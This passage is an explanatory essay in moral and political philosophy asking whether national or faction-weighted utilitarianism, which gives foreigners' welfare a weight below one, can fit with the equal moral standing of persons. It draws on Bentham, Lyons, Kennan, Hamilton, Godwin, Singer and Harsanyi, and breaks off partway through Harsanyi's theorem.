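# National Utilitarianism and the Equal Moral Standing of Persons

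## National, factional and global utilitarianism, and what equal standing means

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, where a person's welfare is how well their life goes. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave the theory its classical form in Britain between the 1770s and the 1860s. Its usual version, global utilitarianism, counts everyone's welfare equally. National utilitarianism is the view that a state should maximise a sum in which its own citizens' welfare counts fully and foreigners' welfare counts less or not at all. Faction-relative utilitarianism gives the same kind of priority to a party, a class or an ethnic group. The question is whether anyone can hold a view of this kind and also hold that all persons have equal moral standing, meaning that no person as such matters more than another.

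National utilitarianism seems at first to be incompatible with equal moral standing, because utilitarians usually defend their theory as the one on which nobody counts for more than one. The phrase comes from a dictum that Mill credited to Bentham. Marco Guidi's 2008 history of the dictum, *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, quotes Mill's view that the principle of utility has no rational meaning unless one person's happiness counts exactly as much as another's. A utilitarian who gives up equal weights therefore seems to give up the theory's most attractive feature. However, the closest wording in Bentham's own works mentions only the people of one country. Daniel Muñoz's *Each Counts for One* (2024) follows the philosopher Gerald Postema in tracing it to a work on judicial evidence, where Bentham wrote that "every individual in the country tells for one". We can't conclude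 much from three words in a treatise on evidence, but they show how easily "everybody" can come to mean "everybody here".

The same thing happens on a larger scale in political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice*, liberal theorists start from the premise that all human beings deserve equal moral consideration, then work out their guarantees of equality for the citizens of a single state. Nobody chooses a birthplace, so citizenship looks as arbitrary as race or sex. Yet people commonly think they owe something extra to their fellow citizens. Carl Knight (2009), in *Describing Equality*, lists some theories that fail even a minimal demand of equality: those that give more to white people, Christians, men or the middle class, unless the inequality is a means of equalising something else. Nations aren't on his list, and much of the dispute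 is about whether theories that favour one nation fail the same demand.

### The weighting formula

Let C be the total change in welfare that a policy brings to a state's citizens, and F the total change that it brings to everyone else. The value of the policy is then

V = C + w × F

where w, the outsider weight, is the number by which the state multiplies outsiders' welfare before adding it. Global utilitarianism sets w at 1. Strict national utilitarianism sets it at 0, so that foreigners' gains and losses drop out altogether. Partial forms put it somewhere in between. For a faction, C stands for the welfare of its members and the rest stays the same. All these views assume that welfare comes in units that one can compare across people, which is controversial in itself, but they don't differ about it.

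Suppose a policy raises citizens' welfare by 10 units and reduces foreigners' welfare by 30. If foreigners' welfare has weight w relative to citizens', the policy's value is 10 − 30w, which is positive when w is below one third.

| Outsider weight (w) | Value of the policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | reject |
| 1/2 | −5 | reject |
| 1/3 | 0 | indifferent |
| 1/4 | +2.5 | approve |
| 0 | +10 | approve |

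More generally, a policy that gives citizens b units and costs foreigners c units passes when w is below b/c. So a state with a weight of one quarter will let foreigners lose up to four units for each unit its citizens gain.

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so a state that counts its citizens double and foreigners once will rank every policy exactly as a state with w = 1/2 does. Saying "we don't count foreigners for less, we just count our own people extra" therefore sounds kinder but describes the same policy. The formula also does not distinguish between harming and not helping. If w = 1/4, the state will impose a loss of 30 units of welfare on foreigners to gain 10 for its citizens, and it will refuse to give up 10 units of its citizens' welfare to bring foreigners 30. Many people who would accept the refusal would object to imposing the loss.

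A simple check for whether a sum treats people alike comes from voting theory. A voting rule is anonymous if the result never changes when people trade preferences, and Muñoz argues that this is what "each counts for one" means. One can apply the check to the policy above by giving the gain of 10 to the foreigners and the loss of 30 to the citizens. With w = 1, the total is −20 before and after the swap. With w = 1/4, it falls from +2.5 to −27.5. National utilitarianism is thus anonymous among citizens, since no citizen counts for more than any other, but not across the border. If equal standing were only anonymity, this would show that national utilitarianism denies foreigners equal standing. But Muñoz draws his analogy for rescue cases in which the rescuer has no special obligations to anybody in danger, and a defender of national weights is likely to appeal to such obligations.

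"National utilitarianism" and "faction-relative utilitarianism" are descriptive labels, not names of philosophical schools, but the literature contains some related terms. J. H. Burns's *Happiness and Utility* (2005) discusses David Lyons's term "parochial" for a principle that considers only people within one's own community. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote of a "national ideal" of government in *The Elements of Politics*. A wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, classifies extra weight for "fellow nationals" as partialism, along with extra weight for oneself and one's family. In cost-benefit analysis, economists say a person has standing when an official calculation includes that person's gains and losses. This differs from moral standing, since an agency can leave foreigners out of its calculations without anyone there believing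 that foreigners matter less.

### Unequal treatment, money weights and welfare weights

A great deal of inequality is compatible with w = 1, and arguments about national priority often go wrong by missing this.

Treating people unequally can be consistent with giving their happiness equal weight. If one person is thirstier than another and there is only one glass of water, equal weights favour giving it to the thirstier one. Guidi uses thirst to show that impartiality has two parts: it doesn't matter whose happiness is at stake, and people with unequal needs get consideration in proportion to those needs. A government that runs schools at home and none abroad may also be following equal weights, if it is far better at running schools at home. Sidgwick made the general point in *The Methods of Ethics*, in a passage that Arnon Ben-David quotes at length in *Security, Equality, Impartiality,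 and Bentham's Dictum*. On Sidgwick's account, Bentham's dictum fixes how much each person's happiness counts as part of the final goal, but leaves open which rules of conduct will best reach that goal. If the world does best when people mostly look after those close to them, a utilitarian will tell them to do so. This is derived partiality, which is justified only because it serves everyone's welfare, counted equally.

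Unequal weights on money can be mistaken for unequal weights on people's welfare. An extra $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, or as Bentham put it, a rich man's extra happiness is smaller than his extra wealth. Suppose that $100 brings a poor foreigner five units of welfare and a rich citizen one. An official who counts the foreigner's dollars five times as heavily as the citizen's gives their welfare equal weight, so he isn't favouring foreigners. An official who adds up dollars without weighting them favours the citizen. A unit of welfare costs $20 to produce in the foreigner and $100 in the citizen, so this official values the foreigner's welfare at a fifth of the citizen's.

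Claims that some people feel more than others belong with these cases. Bentham thought that nobody could measure how people's capacities for happiness differ, and he proposed assuming that they are equal because that general assumption was likely to be nearest the truth. A nationalist who replied that his own people get more joy out of the same goods would be disputing the size of the benefits. He could weigh each unit of welfare equally and still give his own people most of the goods. His claim is probably false, but it is a factual claim that evidence could in principle refute.

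The remaining dispute is about giving unequal weight to welfare itself. In this case, everyone agrees that the policy affects the foreigner exactly as much as the citizen, but the state still multiplies the foreigner's gain or loss by a number below one. Prioritarians also weight welfare unequally, since they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. But their weights depend on how badly a person's life is going, not on who the person is, so their totals stay the same if two people trade places. The weights that national and global utilitarians disagree about depend on national membership.

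### One country's welfare, or each country's own

"States should put the nation first" can mean that everyone should promote the welfare of one particular country, say France, or that each state should promote the welfare of its own people. The French government would act the same way under both principles, so people in France can easily overlook the difference.

Suppose a policy benefits France by 10 units and harms Spain by 30, and outsiders count for nothing. If everyone should promote France's welfare, the Spanish government ought to welcome the policy. If each state should promote its own people's welfare, Spain ought to oppose it, for exactly the same kind of reason that France has for going ahead.

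Philosophers call the principle about France agent-neutral, because it gives every agent the same aim, and the principle about each state's own people agent-relative, because it gives different agents different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* quotes a test from the philosopher Thomas Nagel: a reason is agent-relative if its general form has to refer back to the person who has it. The second principle meets this test because the words "its own" refer back to the state. Nagel's example has the same structure as the quarrel between France and Spain. If everyone has reason to want what is in their own interest, and something is good for Jones but bad for Smith, then Jones has a reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same reason to want it not to.

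Someone who thinks the whole world should serve France has to explain what is special about the French, but someone who thinks each state should serve its own people doesn't have to rank peoples. Alasdair MacIntyre's account of patriotism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it in its entry on international justice, is of the second type. I pursue the interests of my community and assume that you will pursue the interests of yours. National utilitarianism, as defined above, is agent-relative too. Factional views divide in the same way, between "society should serve the aristocracy" and "each party should serve its own supporters".

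### Special obligations

Those who think that a state may favour its citizens usually argue that it has special obligations to them. A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people because of a relation to them, such as kinship, promise or citizenship. We owe natural duties to all persons simply because they are persons.

Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate the difference. If you know that someone has poisoned the drink of the stranger next to you at a bar, you have to warn her. You have this duty only because you know about the poison and are close enough to speak, so anyone else in your position would have it too. But if you have promised a friend to remind her, whenever she starts to drink, that she has given up alcohol for Lent, the duty is yours because of the promise. The person on the next stool doesn't share it, even if he could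 remind her just as easily.

Utilitarians can accommodate something that looks like a special obligation to friends, because friendship is valuable, we know what our friends need, and people suffer when those they rely on let them down. But if you can give x units of welfare to a friend or x + 1 to a stranger, with no further effects on anybody, a utilitarian has to choose the stranger. Someone who believes in genuine special obligations thinks that the friendship counts in its own right, and that one extra unit may not outweigh it.

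The same test works for states. Imagine a finance ministry that gives foreigners a weight of one quarter because its economists have found that the whole world does better when ministries do this. Its partiality is derived, and its fundamental weight for foreigners is 1. If the economists change their minds, the ministry should change its practice, whereas a ministry whose fundamental weight for foreigners was below 1 would carry on as before.

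A special obligation also doesn't have to be a multiplier. A state that has promised its citizens pensions owes them something it doesn't owe foreigners, but it can keep that promise without treating a unit of a citizen's welfare as worth more than a unit of a foreigner's. So someone could believe firmly in obligations between compatriots and still reject the formula with w below 1.

### Four readings of equal standing

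Nearly everyone in this debate says that people are morally equal. In *The Justification of Equality*, a 1977 lecture, Nagel found the same agreement in arguments over economic equality. He compared utilitarians with defenders of individual rights and with egalitarians who put the worst off first, and concluded that all of them assume the moral equality of persons but disagree about what it consists in. Utilitarians think it means that each person's interests count fully in the sum. Defenders of rights think it means that each person has the same claim against interference by others, and egalitarians think it means that each person has an equal claim to the good things in life. In a footnote, Nagel credits John Rawls with a related distinction between treating people equally and respecting their right "to be treated as equals", which Rawls thought more basic. Knight quotes Amartya Sen's similar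 claim that every theory of social arrangements that has lasted demands equality of something.

A government can conclude little from the claim that all persons have equal standing without knowing what equal standing requires. Four readings of it matter in the argument over national weights.

On the **equal-weight reading**, equal standing requires that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Mill understood the dictum this way, and this reading permits only w = 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarianism, the example of a non-egalitarian is someone who thinks that members of a higher caste or a favoured race should count for more in moral calculations. An advocate of the equal-weight reading would say the same of someone who thinks that members of a favoured nation should count for more.

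On the **same-rule reading**, equal standing requires that one rule bind and protect everyone alike, even if it requires different agents to favour different people. "Each state should promote its own citizens' welfare" easily meets this standard, but "everyone should promote France's welfare" fails it. MacIntyre's patriotism has the form this reading requires, although he presents it as a rival to the principle that everyone counts for one.

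On the **justifiability reading**, equal standing requires that one be able to justify a practice to each person it affects, outsiders included. Rekha Nath (2011), in *Equal Standing in the Global Community*, describes a group of theorists who start from a thought like this. They hold that global rules on such things as trade and property shape people's lives, that human beings could change these rules, and that everyone subject to them can therefore demand a justification for them. Nath thinks these theorists get too much out of too little, since on their view even one shared rule about the use of a river would commit two otherwise separate societies to reducing the inequalities between them. (She uses "equal standing" more narrowly, for full inclusion in the political and social life of an association.)

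On the **minimum-protection reading**, equal standing requires respect for everyone's basic rights and needs, but permits favouring some people beyond that. Many people seem to hold something close to this view. Nath observes that many accept a duty to end extreme poverty wherever it occurs, while further duties to people in distant countries are controversial.

The four readings of equal standing can lead to different conclusions about the same case. A government has a health fund that would bring 10 units of welfare to patients at home or 12 to patients abroad. It gives foreigners' welfare half weight, so it compares 10 with 6 and spends the money at home. Every other government follows the same rule. On two of the readings, whether the decision respects equal standing also depends on facts about the patients abroad.

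| What the money would buy abroad | Equal-weight | Same-rule | Justifiability | Minimum-protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee operations in an equally rich country | no | yes | arguably yes | yes |
| Knee operations in a poor country where basic needs are met | no | yes | probably no | yes |
| Treatment for a fatal disease in a poor country | no | yes | no | no |

The equal-weight answer is the same in every row, because 12 is always more than 10. The same-rule answer doesn't change either, because the foreign government always has the same permission to favour its own patients. The justifiability answer depends on how much that government can do for its patients with this permission. The government of an equally rich country has just as much money to spend on them, but the government of a poor country has hardly any, and it is difficult to see why patients there should be content with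 its having the same permission. The minimum-protection answer changes only in the last row, where the patients abroad will die without the treatment.

The justifiability column is the least certain of the four because it depends on which complaints count as reasonable. Even the patients in the equally rich country could point out that both peoples might do better if each health fund went wherever it did the most good. Global utilitarianism can also fail on the minimum-protection reading. Under equal weights, enough small benefits can outweigh the loss of something that one person can't live without, and Nagel remarks that in a utilitarian calculation the claims of others can completely outvote anyone's claim. No choice of w prevents this, so anyone who wants a guaranteed minimum has to add it to the formula as a separate condition.

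## The case that a government should serve only the governed

The best defence of strict national utilitarianism starts from what a government is for, and involves no claim about how much foreigners matter. A people sets up a government to look after its affairs. The government binds those people by its laws, spends their taxes and can send them to war, and it has no such power over people who live elsewhere. Since its power and money come from one group, it owes its efforts to that group. A lawyer owes her efforts to her client in the same way, but she doesn't think he matters more than the person on the other side of the case. She would have worked just as hard for that person if he had hired her first.

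The American diplomat George Kennan (1985), in *Morality and Foreign Policy*, defended this position with the same comparison. He called government "an agent, not a principal", meaning that it acts on someone else's behalf. In his view, a government's first duty is to the interests of the society it represents, which are chiefly to be safe from attack, to keep its political life intact and to have its people live well. Its job is to serve these interests, not the moral impulses some citizens feel to do good abroad. Kennan thought that a government needs no moral justification for pursuing them. However, he added that a government is open to moral reproach if it doesn't concede the same legitimacy to other countries' security needs as it claims for its own. A strict national utilitarian can't accept this condition, because they give foreigners' welfare a weight of 0.

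Alexander Hamilton had reached a similar position with a different argument in *Pacificus No. IV* (1793). Critics of American neutrality were saying that the United States owed France gratitude for its help in the Revolution. Hamilton replied that a nation has a much stronger duty than an individual to be guided by its own welfare, because a government's measures affect millions of living people and most future generations, while a private person's choices mostly affect himself. He concluded that a nation can rarely justify being generous at its own expense, though an individual often can.

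The obvious gap in this argument is that France also had millions of people and future generations. A government's decisions matter more when they affect more people, but that doesn't show which people should count. Hamilton also wasn't defending a weight of 0 for foreigners. He wanted nations to follow their interests "as far as justice and good faith permit", and he approved of favours that do another nation essential good without real detriment to the giver. A government that gave foreigners no weight would have no reason to do such favours.

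### Did Bentham hold this view?

Neither Kennan nor Hamilton was making a utilitarian argument, but David Lyons's *In the Interest of the Governed* (1973) attributes a utilitarian version to Bentham. On Lyons's reading, Bentham's standard was the community's interest in politics and the agent's own interest in private ethics. Lyons derived both from the idea that one should promote the interests of the people one directs. A person deciding how to spend an evening directs only himself, while a parliament passing a law directs everybody in the country. An early commentary, *Bentham on Public and Private Ethics* (1974), called this "a major new interpretation" and said that anyone who accepted it could go on calling Bentham a utilitarian only by revising what the word meant.

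Lyons built his case mainly on *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, the last chapter of Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham defines ethics there as the art of directing men's actions towards the greatest possible happiness "on the part of those whose interest is in view". He calls this art private ethics, or "self-government", when a man directs his own actions, and the art of government when he directs other people's. The book's opening chapter also gives Lyons some support. In it, Bentham writes that a measure of government conforms to the principle of utility when it tends to add more to the happiness of the community than it takes away, and that the community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. Read literally, this is the formula V = C + w × F without its second term.

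The principle that Lyons found has an unusual boundary because it favours the people a government rules, whatever their nationality. Foreign residents and the people of a conquered province would count fully. The principle also leaves out many people whom a government harms. Suppose a government lets a power station near the border burn cheap coal, and the smoke drifts into the next country. The government directs the station's owners but not the neighbours who breathe the smoke, so the harm to the neighbours' health has no weight in its decision.

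Burns replied that Bentham meant the people an action affects, not the people it directs. Bentham's principle of utility refers to the happiness of "the party whose interest is in question", and the neighbours clearly have an interest in the smoke. Burns argued that Bentham constantly refers to "the community" because of his audience. Bentham wrote the *Introduction* to precede a plan for a penal code, and he was addressing legislators, who have to be concerned almost exclusively with their own communities. A manual for family doctors might likewise speak only of "the patient" without implying that other people's health is unimportant.

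The last chapter of the *Introduction* also contains lines that are hard to reconcile with Lyons's reading. Bentham says that there is no case in which a private man ought not to aim at his own happiness "and of that of his fellow-creatures", which doesn't sound like a private ethics of self-interest. A few lines earlier he says that private ethics and legislation ought to have the happiness of "precisely the same" people in view, whereas a dual standard would give them different people. He wrote elsewhere in the book that the dictates of utility are those of "the most extensive and enlightened" benevolence, and in a footnote to a later edition he restated his principle as the greatest happiness of "all those whose interest is in question".

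His later writings support both readings. In 1822 he said that in stating the greatest-happiness formula he seemed to have made "a declaration of peace and good will to all men". In 1823 he applied the formula expressly to "the members of this political state". Burns quotes both passages and sensibly warns against making too much of the earlier one, a casual remark with a biblical echo.

Marchetti (2017), in *Classical International Utilitarianism*, also rejects Lyons's reading, arguing that a universal principle at one level can support a parochial principle at the level below. This would be derived partiality, and it would explain why Bentham sometimes wrote like a patriot and sometimes like a cosmopolitan.

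Burns's reading of the texts seems stronger. But he admits that the principle, as he reads it, is flexible, perhaps too flexible, because "the party whose interest is in question" doesn't specify who the party is. And a view that Bentham didn't hold could still be correct. Lyons himself saw that a purely parochial principle would have "frightening possibilities in the realm of international relations". International relations are also where Bentham asked most directly whether a ruler may care only about his own subjects.

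### Bentham on what a sovereign owes to foreigners

Bentham invented the word "international", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), his patron Lord Shelburne encouraged him to write about foreign policy and international law. Armitage (2011), in *Globalizing Jeremy Bentham*, explains that John Bowring and Richard Smith cut up and rearranged the resulting drafts, which date from the later 1780s, to make *Principles of International Law* in the 1830s. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording of *Principles*, although Armitage traces its central phrase, "the common and equal utility of all nations", to a French manuscript of 1786.

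At the start of the first essay in *The Principles of International Law*, Bentham imagines a citizen of the world who has to prepare a code for all nations, and says this person would aim at their common and equal utility. He then asks whether a legislator who acts for one nation has the same duty. Moderation is a virtue in a man pursuing his own interests, but Bentham asks whether it might be a vice, or even treason, in a man commissioned by a whole nation to pursue its interests. Kennan raised the same question two centuries later.

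Bentham separates a sovereign's aim towards his own subjects from his aim towards everyone else. Towards his subjects, he ought to aim at the greatest happiness of the society concerned. If he also aims only at their happiness when he deals with foreigners, the welfare of other men "will be as nothing in his eyes". He will treat them as he treats the beasts, and make them serve his wishes by any means available. Bentham adds that the Greeks, the Romans and every other nation known to history had treated foreigners this way. He therefore saw what follows from giving foreigners' welfare a weight of 0: a government would have a duty to use them in any way that brought even the slightest net gain at home.

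Bentham objects to this on practical grounds. A sovereign who treats foreigners as beasts will meet with resistance, as a man does who treats his neighbours that way. With enough experience, states will look for the path of least resistance, which is the one that best serves all nations taken together. That path is an equilibrium, because once the forces balance there, they are hard to dislodge. The surest way for a sovereign to make his own subjects happy is therefore to act as if his only aim were the welfare of all nations. Bentham compares him to a satellite, which can approach the sun only by following the planet that governs it. His evidence is a rule about captured ships that many states had adopted at the suggestion of Catherine II of Russia. Some of these states were powerful and some were far away, so he doubted that they had acted out of fear, and concluded that they had adopted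 the rule because it was, or seemed, useful to all of them.

This argument reverses derived partiality. The sovereign's end is still his subjects' happiness, and he adopts an impartial aim because it serves that end. If the argument succeeded, a strict national utilitarian and a global one would run the same foreign policy, and the dispute about weights would not matter in practice.

The earlier policy brings citizens 10 units of welfare and takes 30 from foreigners. If the foreigners can retaliate by inflicting a loss of r on the citizens, the strict national utilitarian compares 10 with r. If r is 15, he gives up the policy, as a global utilitarian would. If the foreigners are weak and r is only 2, his people still gain 8 units and he goes ahead. The two views agree only when the victims can retaliate strongly enough, and the size of a people's loss is a poor guide to its power to do so.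 Bentham partly concedes this when he says that resistance between states isn't always as certain or effective as resistance between individuals. His argument is weaker still for aid, since a country in a famine can neither punish a refusal nor repay a gift.

The essay then becomes much more demanding. "For greater simplicity", Bentham replaces the sovereign's own end with the common welfare of nations and works out what a disinterested legislator would forbid. A nation commits a positive offence when it does more evil to foreign nations taken together than good to itself. His examples include seizing a port useful only for attack, closing the seas to other nations, and using force or fraud to stop another nation's trade. A nation commits a negative offence when it refuses a service that would help a foreign nation more than it would harm the nation providing it. His examples include failing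 to help a country that has suffered a misfortune and failing to bring to justice criminals who have injured another nation.

These definitions set the outsider weight at 1. A state commits a positive offence if it imposes a loss of 30 on foreigners to gain 10 at home, and a negative offence if it refuses to give up 10 at home to bring foreigners 30. A rich state that strictly obeyed the rule against negative offences would have to keep sending aid abroad until the next unit would do as much good at home as abroad.

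Bentham probably did not want to go that far. His list of the objects of international law includes a nation doing the greatest good it can to others, "saving the regard which is proper to its own well-being", but he doesn't say how much regard is proper. Gerald Postema's *Utilitarian International Order* finds a similar reservation in Bentham's wider plans, which let a nation depart from an arrangement that works greatly to its disadvantage. Bentham's essay therefore describes a sovereign who serves his subjects by means of the common good and a legislator who weighs all nations equally, but it also allows a nation some unspecified degree of regard for itself. Bentham never accepts the position he describes at the start, in which foreigners are to a ruler what grass is to cattle. Sidgwick, who was not hostile to national feeling, also rejected the idea that a state should consider only its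 own interests.

### What an agent may do for a client

The equilibrium argument is about how a government should serve its people, so it is compatible with the agency argument's claim that serving them is the government's whole task. The agency argument's weak point is that an agent may favour his client only within limits, and the client's own obligations set many of those limits.

People can pass on to an agent only the permissions they have. If a hundred villagers may not tip their rubbish into the next village's well, the manager they elect may not do it for them, even if he has sincerely promised to put the village first. *Loopholes in moralities* (Pogge, 1992) shows how people can evade a morality without this limit. If a harmful policy is wrong when I carry it out myself but innocent when a dedicated representative does it for me, I have a reason to hire a representative, and I can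 get round any protection that other people are supposed to have against me. Pogge finds the same kind of loophole in moralities that require less economic justice across borders than within them. They give people a reason to draw new borders, as the rulers of apartheid South Africa did when they created "homelands". Lyons's principle seems vulnerable too, because a government that owed its concern only to the governed could shed the obligation by ceasing to govern them.

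A defender of the agency argument can answer that governments do have powers that no citizen has. The state can imprison or tax my neighbour, and I can't. But the usual justifications for these powers are that the people who live under them get order and public services in return and, in a democracy, have a vote. People in the next country get none of this, so such justifications can't explain why a government may harm them for its citizens' benefit. Kennan's own view of responsibility also counts against such harm. He thought that the US government had little responsibility for how other governments behave, because it lacked the power to change them. For America's own actions, he wrote, the connection between power and responsibility is "integral". By that reasoning, a government is responsible for the smoke it sends over the border, because it has the power to stop.

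The comparison with lawyers also gives the strict view less support than it seems to. A lawyer can safely ignore the other side's interests partly because the other side has its own lawyer and a judge will decide the case. Even then, she may not forge documents or threaten witnesses. Bentham pointed out that no arbitrator between nations is strong enough to remove all hope of resistance, which leaves war as the only procedure. There is therefore more reason to restrain a government acting for its citizens than a lawyer acting for a client, because no court protects the other side.

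None of this shows that a government must help foreigners. Bentham asks whether a sovereign ought ever to sacrifice his subjects' interests for the advantage of foreigners, and answers, "Why not?", provided that it would have been praiseworthy for the subjects to make the sacrifice themselves. He argues that if probity is praiseworthy in each subject, it can hardly stop being so in all of them together. On this view, a government acting as its subjects' agent takes on their virtues as well as their interests.

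A good reply is that generosity deserves praise because the giver bears the cost, and an official who gives away public money doesn't bear it. I might deserve praise for giving half my savings to a hospital abroad, but if my bank gives the money away without my permission, it has robbed me. Hamilton was right about this when he contrasted individuals with nations, and so was Kennan when he warned about moral impulses that only some citizens share. Kennan suspected that American moral campaigns abroad often reflected pressure from influential minorities with a special interest in the country concerned, in which case a few citizens were acting on their ideals with resources that belonged to everyone.

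Bentham's test therefore needs a distinction between what citizens owe and what it would be kind of them to give. My bank may not make donations for me, but the executor of my will has to pay my debts before my children get anything, whether or not they approve. If a country's citizens owe compensation for damage they have done, or owe help to people who are starving, their government can pay without giving away money that was theirs to keep. Gifts beyond this need the citizens' authority, which they can give through elections and budgets, as they do for museums and opera houses that many taxpayers never visit.

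Whether a government may refuse aid depends on how much its citizens owe to foreigners, which the agency argument doesn't establish. If citizens ought to give a foreigner's welfare the same weight as their own, so should the government that acts for them, and if they may give it half weight, so may the government. But an agent has less freedom than the people she acts for. A private person may keep her money or give it away, while an official with the same choice and no instructions ought to keep it for the people she represents. The argument therefore turns a permission to favour one's own side into a duty to do so, but only within the limits of what the citizens themselves may do.

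This is a role-based duty, and the weighting formula describes it badly. With w at 0, a government following the formula must impose any loss on foreigners that brings a gain at home, and nothing in the relation between agent and client supports that. The duty also doesn't imply that foreigners matter less. If a French trade negotiator resigns on Friday and starts work for the Spanish government on Monday, she then owes her efforts to the Spanish instead of the French, but the people of both countries matter as much as they did before.

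## The case that unequal weights deny equal standing

A government acting as its citizens' agent may favour them only as far as they may favour one another, so how far it may do so depends on what a person owes to strangers abroad. Impartialists hold that someone's claim to help depends on what she needs and how much good the help would do, whatever her nationality. If they are right, a state that gives foreigners' welfare a weight below 1 treats foreigners as if they mattered less.

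### Godwin's fire

William Godwin's *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* appeared in 1793, the year Hamilton argued that nations may be more selfish than individuals. Godwin thought the same morality governs both. In his most famous example, the palace of Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, is on fire, and you can save either him or a servant. Fénelon has just conceived *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of error and vice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), the servant in the first edition is a chambermaid who turns out to be your mother. Later editions replace her with a valet, who might be your father, but Godwin's answer is still to save Fénelon.

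In *Principles of Society*, the second book of a later edition, Godwin asks "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could justify overturning an impartial judgement. My father may be a fool or a liar, and being mine doesn't make him any better. Godwin rejects gratitude on similar grounds. You and I can't both be right to prefer our own benefactors, since mine can't be both better and worse than yours. He thinks we should judge people as an angelic spectator would, from a height and without our prejudices.

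Godwin also applied this reasoning to countries. He called the love of one's country an illusion that impostors had invented to make the multitude their "blind instruments", and he told his readers to benefit man "wherever he exists". He thought a wise man might well fight for his own country's liberty, but that the same argument should lead the man to fight for any other country's, as far as he had the opportunity and ability.

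Godwin's fire example is an odd way to support equal standing, because he thinks Fénelon is worth more than the valet. Part of his reason is the good that the book will do, which a global utilitarian would count too. But he also says that Fénelon is further removed than the valet from "the state of a mere animal". His question about "my" would work better if the fire threatened two equally useful strangers, one of them my compatriot.

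His argument about benefactors also assumes that preferring someone means ranking him above other people. If I can owe my benefactor something without thinking him better than yours, we can both be right to prefer our own. In 1800 Godwin listed "the unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the book's main errors. He came to think that family feeling helps us learn how to benefit others and moves us to do it, though he still would have saved Fénelon.

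### Singer on distance and nationality

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that it makes no moral difference whether the person I help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. In *Outsiders*, a 2004 essay answering his critics, he says that as far as he knows nobody has disputed this about distance itself. Distance can make help less certain to reach the right person or do any good, and a donor should allow for that. His critics object to his claim that we owe as much to the stranger as to the neighbour's child, because they think we have special obligations to family, friends, neighbours and fellow citizens.

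Singer argues that the fact that many people find it obvious that they owe more to their compatriots doesn't show that they do, since people in other times and places found it just as obvious that they owed more to their own race or religion. He proposes accepting a special duty only if we can justify it from an impartial perspective. In this he follows R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, in which people live by simple moral habits and, in calmer moments, keep the habits that do the most good for everyone.

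Favouring one's children passes this test. Some early Israeli kibbutzim, or socialist collectives, raised all their children together and disapproved of parents who showed special love for their own, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to kiss them. Trying to suppress parental love produces guilt and anxiety, and paid staff usually care for children less well than loving parents do. Friendship passes because few people can live happily without it, and gratitude passes because it encourages cooperation. A distant cousin who wants a loan for a house has no special claim, unless relatives belong to a working system of mutual help, as they do in parts of rural India. Singer allows only as much partiality as these benefits require.

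Singer finds the case for favouring compatriots weaker. He thinks that in a world as unequal as ours, Robert Goodin's defence of national duties as an efficient division of labour favours aid abroad. He gives more credit to Christopher Wellman, who offered three impartial reasons to worry more about inequality at home than between countries. Economic inequality within a society can damage its political equality, it can lead to oppression among people who deal with one another, and it makes people feel poor beside their richer neighbours. In response to the third reason, Singer points out that many Mexicans in Tijuana compare themselves with people north of the border. He also thinks that relieving absolute poverty is more urgent than reducing any of these inequalities, because hunger and disease are terrible however much other people have.

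David Miller and others object that impartial ethics rests on a mistaken view of what moves people to act. Singer replies that most people have little natural affection for compatriots they have never met, so this objection would also undermine duties to fellow citizens. He adds that people can act impartially even if most won't. When critics pointed out that he was paying for home care for his mother, who had dementia, he applied the same standard to himself, saying that if the money could clearly have done more good elsewhere, he was wrong to spend it on her.

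Singer has a strong case against anyone who relies on national feeling alone. But some people believe strongly that everyone's welfare counts equally and others don't, so the strength of that belief can't settle the question either. A critic could agree that we should examine our feelings about compatriots and still deny that we should do so from an impartial perspective.

### The swap test

The anonymity check applies to levels of welfare as well as to gains and losses. Suppose ten citizens each have a welfare level of 8 and ten foreigners each have a level of 3. If the two groups swap levels, the world still contains ten people at 8 and ten at 3, so an anonymous rule would give the same total.

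| Outsider weight (w) | Total before the swap | Total after the swap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 | 190 | +50 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 95 | 70 | −25 |
| 1/4 | 87.5 | 50 | −37.5 |
| 0 | 80 | 30 | −50 |

In general, if n citizens have level a and n foreigners have level b, the swap changes the total by n × (1 − w) × (b − a). If a and b differ, this is zero only when w is 1. A weight of 0.99 therefore fails, though by less than a weight of 0, and so does a weight of 2, which favours foreigners. The groups have to be the same size because if ten citizens traded levels with a thousand foreigners, the number of people at each level would change, and so would even an impartial total.

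Passing the swap test doesn't make a rule good. A tyrant who wanted everyone on earth to be as miserable as possible would pass it, since he wouldn't care who suffered.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi showed that anyone who accepts a few principles about risk and agreement has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. He published the proof in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) present it with very little mathematics in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, and the version below follows theirs.

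The first principle is that both individual and moral judgements about risky prospects follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. For Claire in France and Diego in Spain, we can set the utility of each person's worst possible life at 0 and their best at 1. If a middling life is exactly as good for Claire as a 50% chance of her best life and a 50% chance of her worst, its utility is 0.5. Moral value works the same way, with 0 for the outcome where both have their worst lives and 1 for the outcome where both have their best.

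The other principle is the strong Pareto condition. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Now suppose that Claire and Diego each have a middling life, with a utility of 0.5. The proof derives the moral value of this outcome as follows.

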